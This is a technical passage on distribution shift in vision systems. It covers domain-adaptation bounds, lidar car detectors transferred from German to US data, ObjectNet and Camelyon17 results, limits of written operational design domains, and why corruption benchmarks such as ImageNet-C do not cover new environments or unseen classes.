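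A tiny training density is almost as bad as a density of zero. If snow appears in one training image in 10,000 but one operating image in five, each snowy image gets a weight of 2,000. In a test set of 100,000 images, ten snowy ones then carry a fifth of the total weight, and one mistake among them adds two percentage points to the estimated error rate.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with a density above zero. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) sorts distribution shifts by whether the training and test supports are identical, the training support is wider, the test support is wider, or the two partly overlap. Ordinary importance weighting works in the first two cases, but a move to a new environment often falls into one of the last two. The paper handles these by using a novelty detector to divide a validation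 sample from the new environment into images inside and outside the training support. It applies weighting to the inside part and a standard classification loss to the outside part. This method outperformed weighting alone in the paper's experiments, but the classification loss needs correct labels, so someone still has to collect and label images from the region that the old data missed.

### The domain-adaptation bound

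Importance weighting needs the ratio of two densities that nobody can write down for photographs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took another approach and proved an upper limit on the error in a new place. Their theorem covers yes-or-no classification, such as whether an image region contains a pedestrian. Let $S$ be the source (the old place), $T$ the target (the new one), and $H$ the set of all classifiers that a given design can become with different weights. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

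$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the classifier's error rate in the new place and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ its error rate in the old one, which ordinary testing measures.

The middle term compares the unlabelled images from the two places, $D_S$ and $D_T$:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left|\Pr_{S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\right|.$$

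The distance between two environments is twice the largest change in how often a pair of classifiers disagrees, where the pair can be any two from a set $H$ of classifiers of the same design. If two versions of a network disagree on 1% of German images and 30% of American ones, the distance is at least 0.58. The distance measures differences that matter for the task. If the only difference is a slightly different blue in the sky, and no classifier in $H$ responds to the sky, the distance is zero.

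The last term is the combined error of the best single classifier for both places:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)].$$

Let $h^*$ be this best classifier. In the new place, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the old place by at most half the distance. They can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate in the old place is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound. If the source error is 3%, half the distance is 12% and $\lambda$ is 4%, the error in the new place is at most 19%.

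Developers can estimate the distance from unlabelled photographs, but not $\lambda$, because it includes $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, an error rate in the new place that they can't measure without labels from there. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) calls this term "unobserved". *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that $\lambda$ is zero if the same labelling rule is correct in both places and the design can represent that rule. That is reasonable to hope for when the only objects are cars and people, but the bound is only as trustworthy as this assumption, and new classes violate it. By the same reasoning as in the yes-or-no case, if 5% of the objects in a new city belong to classes the system has no label for, every classifier gets those wrong and $\lambda$ is at least 5%.

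Many adaptation methods train the network to produce similar internal features for images from the sampled and operating environments. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this can be insufficient if no single classifier has a low error in both.

For large networks the measurable terms are a problem too. If a design is flexible enough for two versions to agree on every old image and disagree on every new one, half the distance is 1 and the bound is above 100%. The correction for finite samples is

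$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $m'$ is the number of unlabelled images from each place, $1-\delta$ is the probability that the bound holds, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the design can fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels. With a million images from each place, a VC dimension of 1,000 and $\delta = 0.05$, the correction alone is 68 percentage points. Modern vision networks generally have far larger VC dimensions. A bound of more than 100% doesn't imply that the model will fail, of course. It gives no information either way.

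Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm without target labels can guarantee success from covariate shift plus only one of the other two conditions, a small distance or a small $\lambda$. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a line, and the only classifiers allowed are those that answer "1" to the left of some threshold and "0" to the right. Source points, all labeled 0, alternate with target points, all labeled 1. The distance between the two sets is therefore small, and it shrinks as the number of points grows. For each set there is a threshold that classifies it perfectly, but with six points in each set, every threshold has a combined error of at least 5/6.

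Covariate shift holds in this example because no point occurs in both sets, so no point changes its label. Similarly, two cameras almost never record exactly the same pixels, so the assumption that identical images have identical labels is nearly impossible to check. The paper also shows that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, although the two tasks have indistinguishable training data.

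These are worst cases. Labels on real roads don't alternate from one image to the next, and adaptation often works in practice, according to the same paper. The theorems only rule out a guarantee, so whether a particular detector still works in a particular new environment has to be tested.

### From Germany to the United States

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained car detectors on one driving dataset and tested them on others. The German data came from KITTI, which a research vehicle recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather. The American data included Waymo's dataset, from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. The detectors used lidar rather than cameras and drew a three-dimensional box around each car. A detection counted as correct if the volume overlap between the predicted and true boxes was more than 0.7. The score was average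 precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and summarises, over all confidence thresholds, how many cars a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, a detector called PointRCNN scored 85.3% on Waymo's data when it had trained there and 11.9% when it had trained on KITTI. When the boxes were compared from above, which ignores errors in height, the scores were 90.1% and 45.2%. Wang and colleagues then lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes on the KITTI test set to below 40%, and detectors trained on each of the datasets performed about equally well. So the detectors trained elsewhere were finding the cars in KITTI but drawing inaccurate boxes around them.

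The main error was in estimating the size of cars. At the time, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about five metres long, while Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, at about four metres. A lidar measures only the side of a car that faces it, so the network has to infer the rest from the cars in its training data. Small errors in length, width and height compound. If a predicted box fits inside the true one but is 12% too short in each dimension, the overlap is 0.88³, or 68%, and the detection counts as a miss. Measured from above, the overlap is 0.88², or 77%, and the same box passes.

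Wang and colleagues tried several corrections in both directions. These are the scores for unobstructed cars within 30 metres:

| Correction | Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Add the difference in average car size to each predicted box | 16.2% | 3.9% |
| Resize the cars in the training data to the new average, then retrain briefly | 53.3% | 48.7% |
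| Retrain briefly on 10 labelled scenes from the new place | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Replace the size of each detected car with its true size | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| Train in the new place from the start | 85.3% | 82.5% |

Supplying the true object sizes closed 65 points of the 73-point gap between the German-trained and the American-trained detector on Waymo's data. This somewhat overstates the role of size, since even a locally trained detector isn't given the true sizes. On Argoverse, a dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh, the German-trained detector with true sizes scored 65.7%, compared with 57.8% for a detector trained on Argoverse itself.

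Resizing the training cars is the more practical method, because it requires only the average car size in the new place, which vehicle registration records can supply. It closed over half the gap, while using ten labelled scenes closed about four fifths. This fits the theory, in which a few labels from the target provide information that no amount of unlabelled data can.

The datasets differed in more than geography. KITTI's vehicle had one lidar and Waymo's had five, Waymo also recorded at night and in rain, and the annotators followed different rules (Waymo's boxes include a car's side mirrors, unlike KITTI's). Accuracy also fell between American datasets. A detector trained on data that Lyft recorded in Palo Alto scored 64.7% on Waymo's data, about 21 points below a detector trained on Waymo's own. The result doesn't apply directly to cameras, because a camera detector that draws two-dimensional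 boxes has already learned from cars that appear in many sizes at different distances.

Eskandar (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D*, tested nine newer lidar detectors on six benchmarks with changes of sensor, weather and location. Adjusting the detectors' built-in assumptions about object size was still crucial when the location changed, and it greatly improved scores without retraining. Surprisingly, additional clear-weather training data improved performance in bad weather more than bad-weather training data did. The usefulness of training data evidently depends on more than its similarity to the new conditions.

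### Known objects in unusual poses and rooms

The best-known test of image classifiers on familiar objects in unfamiliar settings is *ObjectNet*, a 2019 set of 50,000 photographs. Crowd workers photographed household objects at home, varying the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Of the set's 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet, the large photograph collection that researchers used to train most classifiers at the time. Classifiers from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks.

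Every object in that comparison had a label, so the drop came from pose, background, viewpoint or some other difference between the two sets. A reply from the following year, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), argued that clutter was one such difference. Many ObjectNet photographs contain several objects, and the classifiers received the whole scene instead of a crop around the labelled object. A classifier that answers "towel" for a photograph of a chair next to a towel makes a different mistake from one that can't recognise the chair. Although the ObjectNet paper describes its objects as largely centred and unobstructed, some of the 40–45% drop is probably due to clutter, so the total doesn't measure the effect of pose and background alone.

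*Objaverse* (2022) used computer graphics to separate the effect of pose from that of background. It rendered each three-dimensional object from 12 random orientations against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. It tested versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns from hundreds of millions of captioned web images and can classify objects without further training. The paper reported that even these models were "strongly overfit to standard views of objects". Web photographs, like those in ImageNet, rarely show objects from unusual angles, such as a television from behind.

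Sinha and colleagues report that performance under new conditions often improves most when developers train larger models on larger and more varied data. A web-scale collection widens the support of $p_{train}(x)$, so fewer images from a new place fall outside it. The ObjectNet drop was measured on classifiers trained on about a million images, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate for 2026 models. But more data can still leave a gap if every photographer avoids the same view. A driving dataset may have a similar gap for scenes that test drivers rarely encounter or deliberately avoid, such as a vehicle lying on its side in the car's own lane.

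### Tumour detection in another hospital

Medical images make it easier to separate the effects of changes in appearance from those of changes in class frequency. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, collected at five hospitals, from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. WILDS cuts the microscope images into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and a classifier has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. The tissue is of the same kind at every hospital, and the only classes are tumour and normal, so no new class can appear. Each set also has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so a change in how common tumours are can't explain a drop in accuracy.

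The remaining differences are mostly in appearance. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before photographing it, and earlier research suggests that differences in staining are the main source of variation between hospitals in this kind of data. Patient populations and scanners also differ. A pathologist who moves to another hospital can usually read a slightly pinker slide, but a network that relies on the exact shade may not be able to. Training on data from several hospitals may help the network learn that the shade can vary without changing the diagnosis.

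*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same data, reports a training set of 302,436 patches from three hospitals and a test set for new conditions of 85,054 patches from another hospital. The training patches come from only 30 slides, and the new hospital's come from only 10. Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scan, so they are far from independent. Because the test covers a single new hospital, it can't show how much the result would vary between hospitals.

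Another weakness of the comparison is that the 33,560 patches used to measure performance under familiar conditions come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, while the new hospital's patches come from slides not used in training. Any difference between the two scores therefore includes the effect of new patients and new slides as well as that of a new hospital. A fairer baseline would use new slides from the three old hospitals.

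### What a written ODD leaves out

A written operational design domain (ODD) would probably not list car size or tissue stain. The ODDs for Karlsruhe and Phoenix could be identical apart from the place names, and an engineer could not tell from them that a detector's score might drop from above 80% to 12% between the two cities.

The reason is easy to state in the notation used above. Let $z$ stand for the conditions that the ODD lists and $u$ for everything else that affects the image. Then

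$$p(x) = \sum_{z,u} p(x \mid z,u)\,p(u \mid z)\,p(z).$$

An ODD restricts $z$ to certain values but does not restrict $p(u \mid z)$, such as the range of car sizes on a dry urban road. This distribution can change completely while every listed condition stays within its limits.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this mismatch is fundamental because people write an ODD in terms of what they notice and find difficult, while a network computes from arrays of numbers and may depend on patterns nobody listed. They show a photograph of street art on a building that YOLOv5, a widely used detector, labelled a bus. They also warn against assuming that fog and rain, which are hard for human drivers, are equally hard for a network. If engineers choose test conditions from a human list, they may test rain thoroughly but miss the condition that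 causes the failures, and the good results then create false confidence. In their view, adding detail to the list or more data to the training set would cover a few more cases at best.

They propose that engineers investigate a trained model to find the conditions in which it actually works, and then base the safety analysis on those conditions. Their two-page position paper reports no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the idea is. An engineer might discover that a certain pattern of internal activity predicts errors, but would still need to connect it to something in the world, such as wet cobblestones, before deciding whether the car should avoid it. Retraining can also change the conditions in which the model works, in which case the investigation has to start again.

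A written ODD is still necessary because an operator can't instruct a fleet to avoid an internal activity pattern, and a regulator needs a description that people can read. In the doctoral thesis *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun tries to connect the two by combining the ODD with test results so that the car can estimate its probability of failure under current conditions.

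### Extensions, drift and gaps

A system can end up outside its sampled environment in three ways, which give developers different amounts of warning. One is deliberate extension, where the company decides to operate somewhere new, as Waymo did when it added freeways. The company knows the date in advance, so it can record and label data from the new roads before it carries passengers there. Sinha and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a drone delivery company enters a new country with a limited budget for trial flights. Even limited trial flights supply unlabelled images, and labelling a few of them would reveal an error like the one in car size.

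Gradual drift happens over several years rather than on a particular date, as cars get larger, cities repaint their road markings and electric scooters become common. The system's hardware changes too. Hodge and colleagues list worn sensor mountings, which increase vibration, among the causes of covariate shift. WILDS includes a dataset for gradual drift, in which a model is trained to identify land use from satellite images taken before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 or later, after further construction.

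Drift is difficult to detect from one image at a time. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) use a standard result to explain why in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. Suppose a detector must decide whether an image comes from the old distribution or the new one, and each is equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If $TV$ is 0.2, even the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gabetni and colleagues also found that several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were ineffective against covariate shifts that affect the whole image.

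Groups of images are more informative than single images. A detector with a 40% error rate might flag 60% of new images and 40% of old ones. It would then flag about 600 of 1,000 independent new images, compared with 400 of 1,000 old ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so a car would have to sample over many streets and days. An operator could learn this way that a fleet's surroundings have changed, but not in time to protect the car that records the first unusual frame.

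A gap inside an unchanged ODD gives the least warning, because the condition was within the written limits from the start and the training data happened not to include it. Hodge and colleagues note that developers may consider some data too expensive or too dangerous to collect. In other cases, the ODD itself omits a relevant parameter. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if one more parameter were listed. A landing camera's ODD might specify distance, angle and brightness but omit standing water on the runway. A flooded runway at the right distance, angle and brightness would then pass every check.

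Kaakai and colleagues also show how a specification and actual use can diverge. In their example, a learned component for take-off has an ODD that covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers overlooked them, the component will operate at up to perhaps Mach 0.5, and the designers will discover the missing requirement only in service. They do know that they have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero feet and above and leave lower altitudes to the rest of the system. This works because the system can use an altimeter to check which side of the limit it is on, whereas no instrument on a car measures whether the local vehicles are longer than the ones in the training data.

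## Why tests on corrupted images do not cover these conditions

Developers who have no photographs of a new condition can make some by altering the ones they already have. A short program can blur a street scene or add noise to it, and the original labels stay correct. Tests on these images are inexpensive and repeatable, and many papers offer them as evidence that a vision system is robust. The tests are useful, but they reveal little about how a system handles unseen classes, and they cover only some of the conditions in a widened scope.

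### The three cases side by side

Let $c$ be an alteration such as blur, and let $s$ be its severity. A corruption turns a photograph $x$ into

$$x' = c(x, s), \qquad \Omega(x') = \Omega(x),$$

where $\Omega$ is again the correct answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy over a set $C$ of such alterations:

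$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the training distribution, so every test image starts as the kind of photograph found in the training data, with a label also found there, and the tester then corrupts the image.

If an object's class is unseen, its true label $y$ is not among the model's possible outputs, so accuracy is always zero and useless as a measure. The tester has to check something else, such as whether a detector found the object at all.

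With a widened scope, the label $y$ is on the list of training classes, but many of the inputs lie where the training density $p_{train}(x)$ is close to zero. A badly blurred photograph may lie in such a region too, so density alone doesn't separate the two cases. But the tester knows the original of the blurred photograph and how it was changed. A picture of a junction in Phoenix has no original among training photographs from Karlsruhe, and nobody can write down a function that would turn a Karlsruhe photograph into it.

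| | Corruption shift | Unseen class | Widened scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a correct answer exist among the outputs? | Yes, unless the damage hides the object | No | Yes, for objects of known classes |
| Is there a severity scale? | Yes, the tester sets it | No | Only for single measurable conditions, such as light |
| Can developers list the cases in advance? | Mostly | No | The places, but not every difference that matters |
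| Do simple image statistics reveal it? | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Does training on synthetic examples help? | Yes, though it may not carry over to other corruptions | It may help to flag the object, but can't supply the label | Yes, if the examples reproduce the difference that matters |

By definition, a corruption does not change an image's correct label, but this does not hold for the most severe corruptions. Ferreira and colleagues use a separate category, anomalies, for sensor failures that leave an image without meaning, such as an all-black frame, for which no label is correct.

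**Severity.** Because the tester chooses $s$, they can plot accuracy against severity and see where a model fails. However, the amount of change in the pixels is a poor guide to the harm. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found that their detector tended to do slightly better under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and added brightness alter the whole image but preserve local structure, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels but harms detection badly. There is no such scale from one kind of object to another, such as from a cow to a llama. Researchers can sometimes construct one for changes of surroundings. *CNS-Bench* (2025), for example, uses synthetic images in which a shift grows gradually.

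Engineers know how lenses, sensors and file formats degrade a picture, so they can list most of the common corruptions, but they can't do the same for unusual objects. A company planning a move knows the destination but may not know that a difference in car length will cause trouble there.

Simple statistics can detect noise in an image but may miss an unfamiliar object. Suppose that neighbouring pixels in clean photographs differ with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels, on a scale of 0 to 255. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each pixel raises this to $\sqrt{5^2 + 2 \times 20^2}$, or about 29, which one line of code can detect. A llama that fills 1% of the frame and is 100 levels brighter than the road behind it changes the average brightness by only one level. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, simple statistics also caught noise but few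 ordinary errors. When the operating scope widens, average brightness reveals nightfall but not longer cars.

More elaborate novelty scores detect more novel inputs, but Jaziri and colleagues found that the scores of altered images and of new classes overlapped heavily. An engineer therefore can't tell from a high score whether to clean up the image, discard it or retrain the model.

**Synthetic training examples.** Training on blurred images helps with blur, but Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for others. For unseen objects, Hein and colleagues tried training against noise, which reduced false confidence on only one of three sets of unfamiliar photographs. Resizing the cars in the training images helped a system developed in Germany work in the United States because Wang and colleagues had already identified the cause of the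 errors.

### How ImageNet-C and its detection versions work

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

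Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}.$$

The main score, mCE, averages a network's error relative to AlexNet's over the 15 types of corruption, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, scored 76.7%. On undamaged photographs its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55% as high, so its advantage was smaller on damaged pictures. A second score compares only the rise in error that the damage causes, and on it ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the newer networks had mainly become more accurate, and hardly more robust.

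"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on its 15 corruption types, because that would lead researchers to overestimate a model's robustness, and it supplies four extra corruptions for use during development. Its benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen before.

Michaelis and colleagues applied the same corruptions to three detection datasets. Their main score is the mean performance over all types and severities,

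$$mPC = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} P_{c,s},$$

where $P_{c,s}$ is the detector's average precision on one type at one severity. Dividing this by the score on clean images gives the share of performance that survives. Faster R-CNN kept 60% on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO (a large set of everyday scenes) and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. The PASCAL figure is not strictly comparable with the others, since its score demands less accurate boxes.

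One simple remedy was to add a copy of each training photograph, repainted in the texture of a randomly chosen painting, to the training set. This helped on all three datasets. On Cityscapes, it raised the score on corrupted images from 12.2 to 17.2 and hardly changed the score on clean ones.

### Whether the gains carry over to unaltered photographs

Such gains would matter much more if a detector that works on artificially corrupted images also worked in a new town. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this for classifiers, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. The paper calls a shift synthetic if it comes from altering images, and natural if the photographs are unmodified. The natural shifts included ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's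 procedure.

A more accurate model tends to do better on every test set, and this can look like robustness. In Taori and colleagues' example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points and the first lost 5. To remove this effect, they took the 78 models with no special robustness training and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond the prediction:

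$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f)).$$

If models with 75% accuracy on the standard test set usually get 63% on the shifted one, a model with the same standard accuracy that gets 65% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

Models' average accuracy on corrupted images was only weakly correlated with their performance on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, which in a linear fit accounts for about 6% of the variation. Several models did far better than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Training on much more varied data was the main exception, but the gains were small. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, while another model trained on the same 300 million extra images showed no gain.

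Performance on a few corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did. But training on these corruptions gave no substantial effective robustness on the natural test sets, so the link doesn't seem causal.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of this result. They collected new natural test sets and tried several kinds of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. One method, AugMix, combines simple operations at random. Here are its effects on the error rate of a ResNet-50:

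| Test photographs | Standard training | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs of 200 ImageNet classes | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions of those classes | 63.9% | 58.9% |
| Shopfronts in North America, 2019 | 27.2% | 26.6% |
| The same region and year, older camera | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7% | 55.4% |

Adding a second method, DeepAugment, which distorts images by running them through an image-processing network with altered internals, reduced the error on renditions to 53.2%. The group also gathered 1,000 photographs that were already blurry when their owners posted them online, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. So artificial blur is a usable substitute for real blur, and some training on artificially distorted images helps with real changes in texture.

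The shopfront test is closer to the problem of a widened scope. The 20 business types were the same in both regions, yet the error roughly doubled in France, and none of the augmentations made much difference. Hendrycks and colleagues point to differences in architecture and shop design. The language on the signs may also matter. In a separate test on photographs of clothing, changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was visible cut the average score from 77.6 to 55.1. AugMix raised the lower score to 57.3, but raised the score on familiar images by at least as much.

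The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Taori and colleagues show that an average corruption score poorly predicts how a classifier will do on a different collection of photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues show that gains on synthetic benchmarks do transfer for blur and texture, and in the later version of their paper Taori and colleagues agree that combining AugMix and DeepAugment gives substantial effective robustness on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with their own results from France. Their objection to ImageNetV2 is fair, though. They cite an estimate that most of its accuracy drop comes from statistical biases in how its makers assembled it.

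### Results from 2025 and 2026

Both studies used classifiers that are now old, and training data have changed since. *LAION-C* (2025) argues that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on huge collections of web images, because those collections already contain blur and compression artefacts. Scores on ImageNet-C are approaching their ceiling, and nobody can tell how much of this is due to general robustness and how much to earlier exposure to the same corruptions. The rule against training on the test corruptions is nearly impossible to follow with billions of scraped images. LAION-C's six new distortions still gave strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, considerable trouble.

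Ordinary image damage can also still cause harm when scores on the old test are high. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested nine common kinds of image editing, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, on six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. The models were generally not robust, and the edits also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that relied on those numbers.

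The best recent evidence for synthetic tests comes from street scenes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and finds a very strong correlation between their scores on artificial corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison and finds a strong correlation for the artificial snow alone. Both conclude that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions.

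That conclusion is too strong for a safety argument. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 on artificial snow and 30, 25 and 20 on real snow. The correlation is perfect, yet real snow halves every score. Raw scores can also correlate because better models do better on everything, which is the effect Taori and colleagues set out to remove. The comparison still supports using artificial corruptions to choose between models for bad weather. ACDC uses the same class list as Cityscapes, so it can't show how a model treats an object outside that list.

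Even the ranking of models may depend on the type of shift and its severity. *CNS-Bench* finds that the order of models changes with severity, including for ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so an average over severity levels can hide which model is better in mild conditions and which in severe ones. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares ways of training a common type of network and finds that the methods rank differently on natural shifts than on ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence, since two of the three methods had only one training run each on ImageNet-C.

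### Fog, snow and night

Weather and darkness are the hardest cases to classify, because each can be both a corruption and a change in the scene.

Of these conditions, fog is the closest to a pure corruption. The strength of the light reaching the camera from an object at distance $d$ is multiplied by $e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ describes how thick the fog is, and scattered grey light fills in the rest. At $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, 37% of the light from a car 50 metres away gets through. A program that knows the distance to every point in a scene can simulate this quite realistically. Real fog also changes behaviour, since drivers slow down and switch on extra lights, but the street still contains much the same objects.

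Darkness is harder to simulate. Lowering the brightness of a daytime photograph and adding noise reproduces the underexposure but not the lighting, which at night comes from headlamps, shop windows and reflections on wet tarmac. The edited photograph also still shows daytime traffic, which differs from traffic at two in the morning.

Artificial snow usually consists of white flecks falling in front of an otherwise unchanged street. Real snow also settles, hiding lane markings and kerbs, and the banks beside the road can narrow it. Ploughs and gritting lorries come out, pedestrians leave uncleared pavements, and drivers follow the ruts instead of the painted lanes. The correct answer may therefore change for software that has to locate the lane, and then the condition $\Omega(x') = \Omega(x)$ fails. A plough is also an unseen class for a detector with no suitable label.

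Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN under both artificial and real conditions. The real photographs came from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and the detector tested on them had trained only on clear-weather images or only on daytime images. The last column below shows how much of the lost performance the detector recovered when they added the repainted images to the training data.

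| Condition | Score in clear or daytime images | Score in the condition | With repainted images added | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 artificial corruptions | 36.4 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Thick simulated fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| Real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
| Real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

The remedy helped in every test, which is why Michaelis and colleagues see a connection between artificial and natural conditions, but it recovered a smaller share of the loss under natural conditions. This would make sense if part of that loss came from changes in the scene that repainting cannot reproduce. However, the comparison is loose, because the artificial and real tests used different datasets and the night images show different streets and traffic from the daytime ones. The snow result probably understates the effect of heavy snowfall, because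 the weather in this dataset is often mild, and many of the images marked "rainy" show only a wet road.

Corruption and widened scope differ in degree. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether someone could have made the new image from a familiar one without changing any objects or correct answers. This is possible for light fog but not for a snowbound street. Unseen classes have a sharp boundary once the developers have fixed the label list and the task, because a label is either on the list or not. Making a corruption more severe never crosses that boundary, since even the thickest artificial fog adds no objects from a new class, such as ploughs.

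### What a good corruption score supports

Corruption benchmarks alter existing images and add no new scenes. The 37,500 images in Cityscapes-C are 75 versions of each of 500 street scenes recorded in three German cities. Anything absent from those streets when they were recorded is also absent from the benchmark.

The original photographs are also not a random sample of what a car will encounter. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) point out that dataset makers usually choose a list of classes and then fill each one with whatever pictures are easy to get. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and a larger sample doesn't remove its biases. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that held-out test images therefore have little statistical basis as evidence about the real world. This seems too strong for some uses. Every X-ray from one hospital over a year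 can, by their own account, serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year, but no comparable sample exists for open roads.

Averaging results across corruption types can also hide complete failures. A detector that keeps 90% of its performance on 12 of the corruptions and fails completely on the other three gets the same relative score, 72%, as one that keeps 72% on all 15. If one of the three is snow, the first detector is useless in snowy weather. A safety team needs separate results for each corruption type and severity.

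A good score on corrupted images supports only a claim about degraded images of known content. For example, a company could claim that on scenes like those in its test set, its detector keeps at least a stated share of its performance under the listed kinds of blur, noise and simulated weather, up to a stated severity. This is useful to know because lenses get dirty and sensors produce noise in the dark. But it gives no reason to expect the detector to find a mattress or measure cars correctly in another country.

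Titles and slogans often suggest wider coverage than the tests provide. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes an out-of-distribution driving competition with 140 registered teams and the subtitle "Drive Anytime Anywhere in Any Condition". The competition tested 18 camera corruptions and three kinds of lidar failure. A winning entry has shown that it can work with damaged sensor data, which is a real achievement, but the listed conditions included no new country or class of object. An operator planning a winter service would still need photographs of real snowploughs and buried lane markings.

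## Scoring images and objects for novelty

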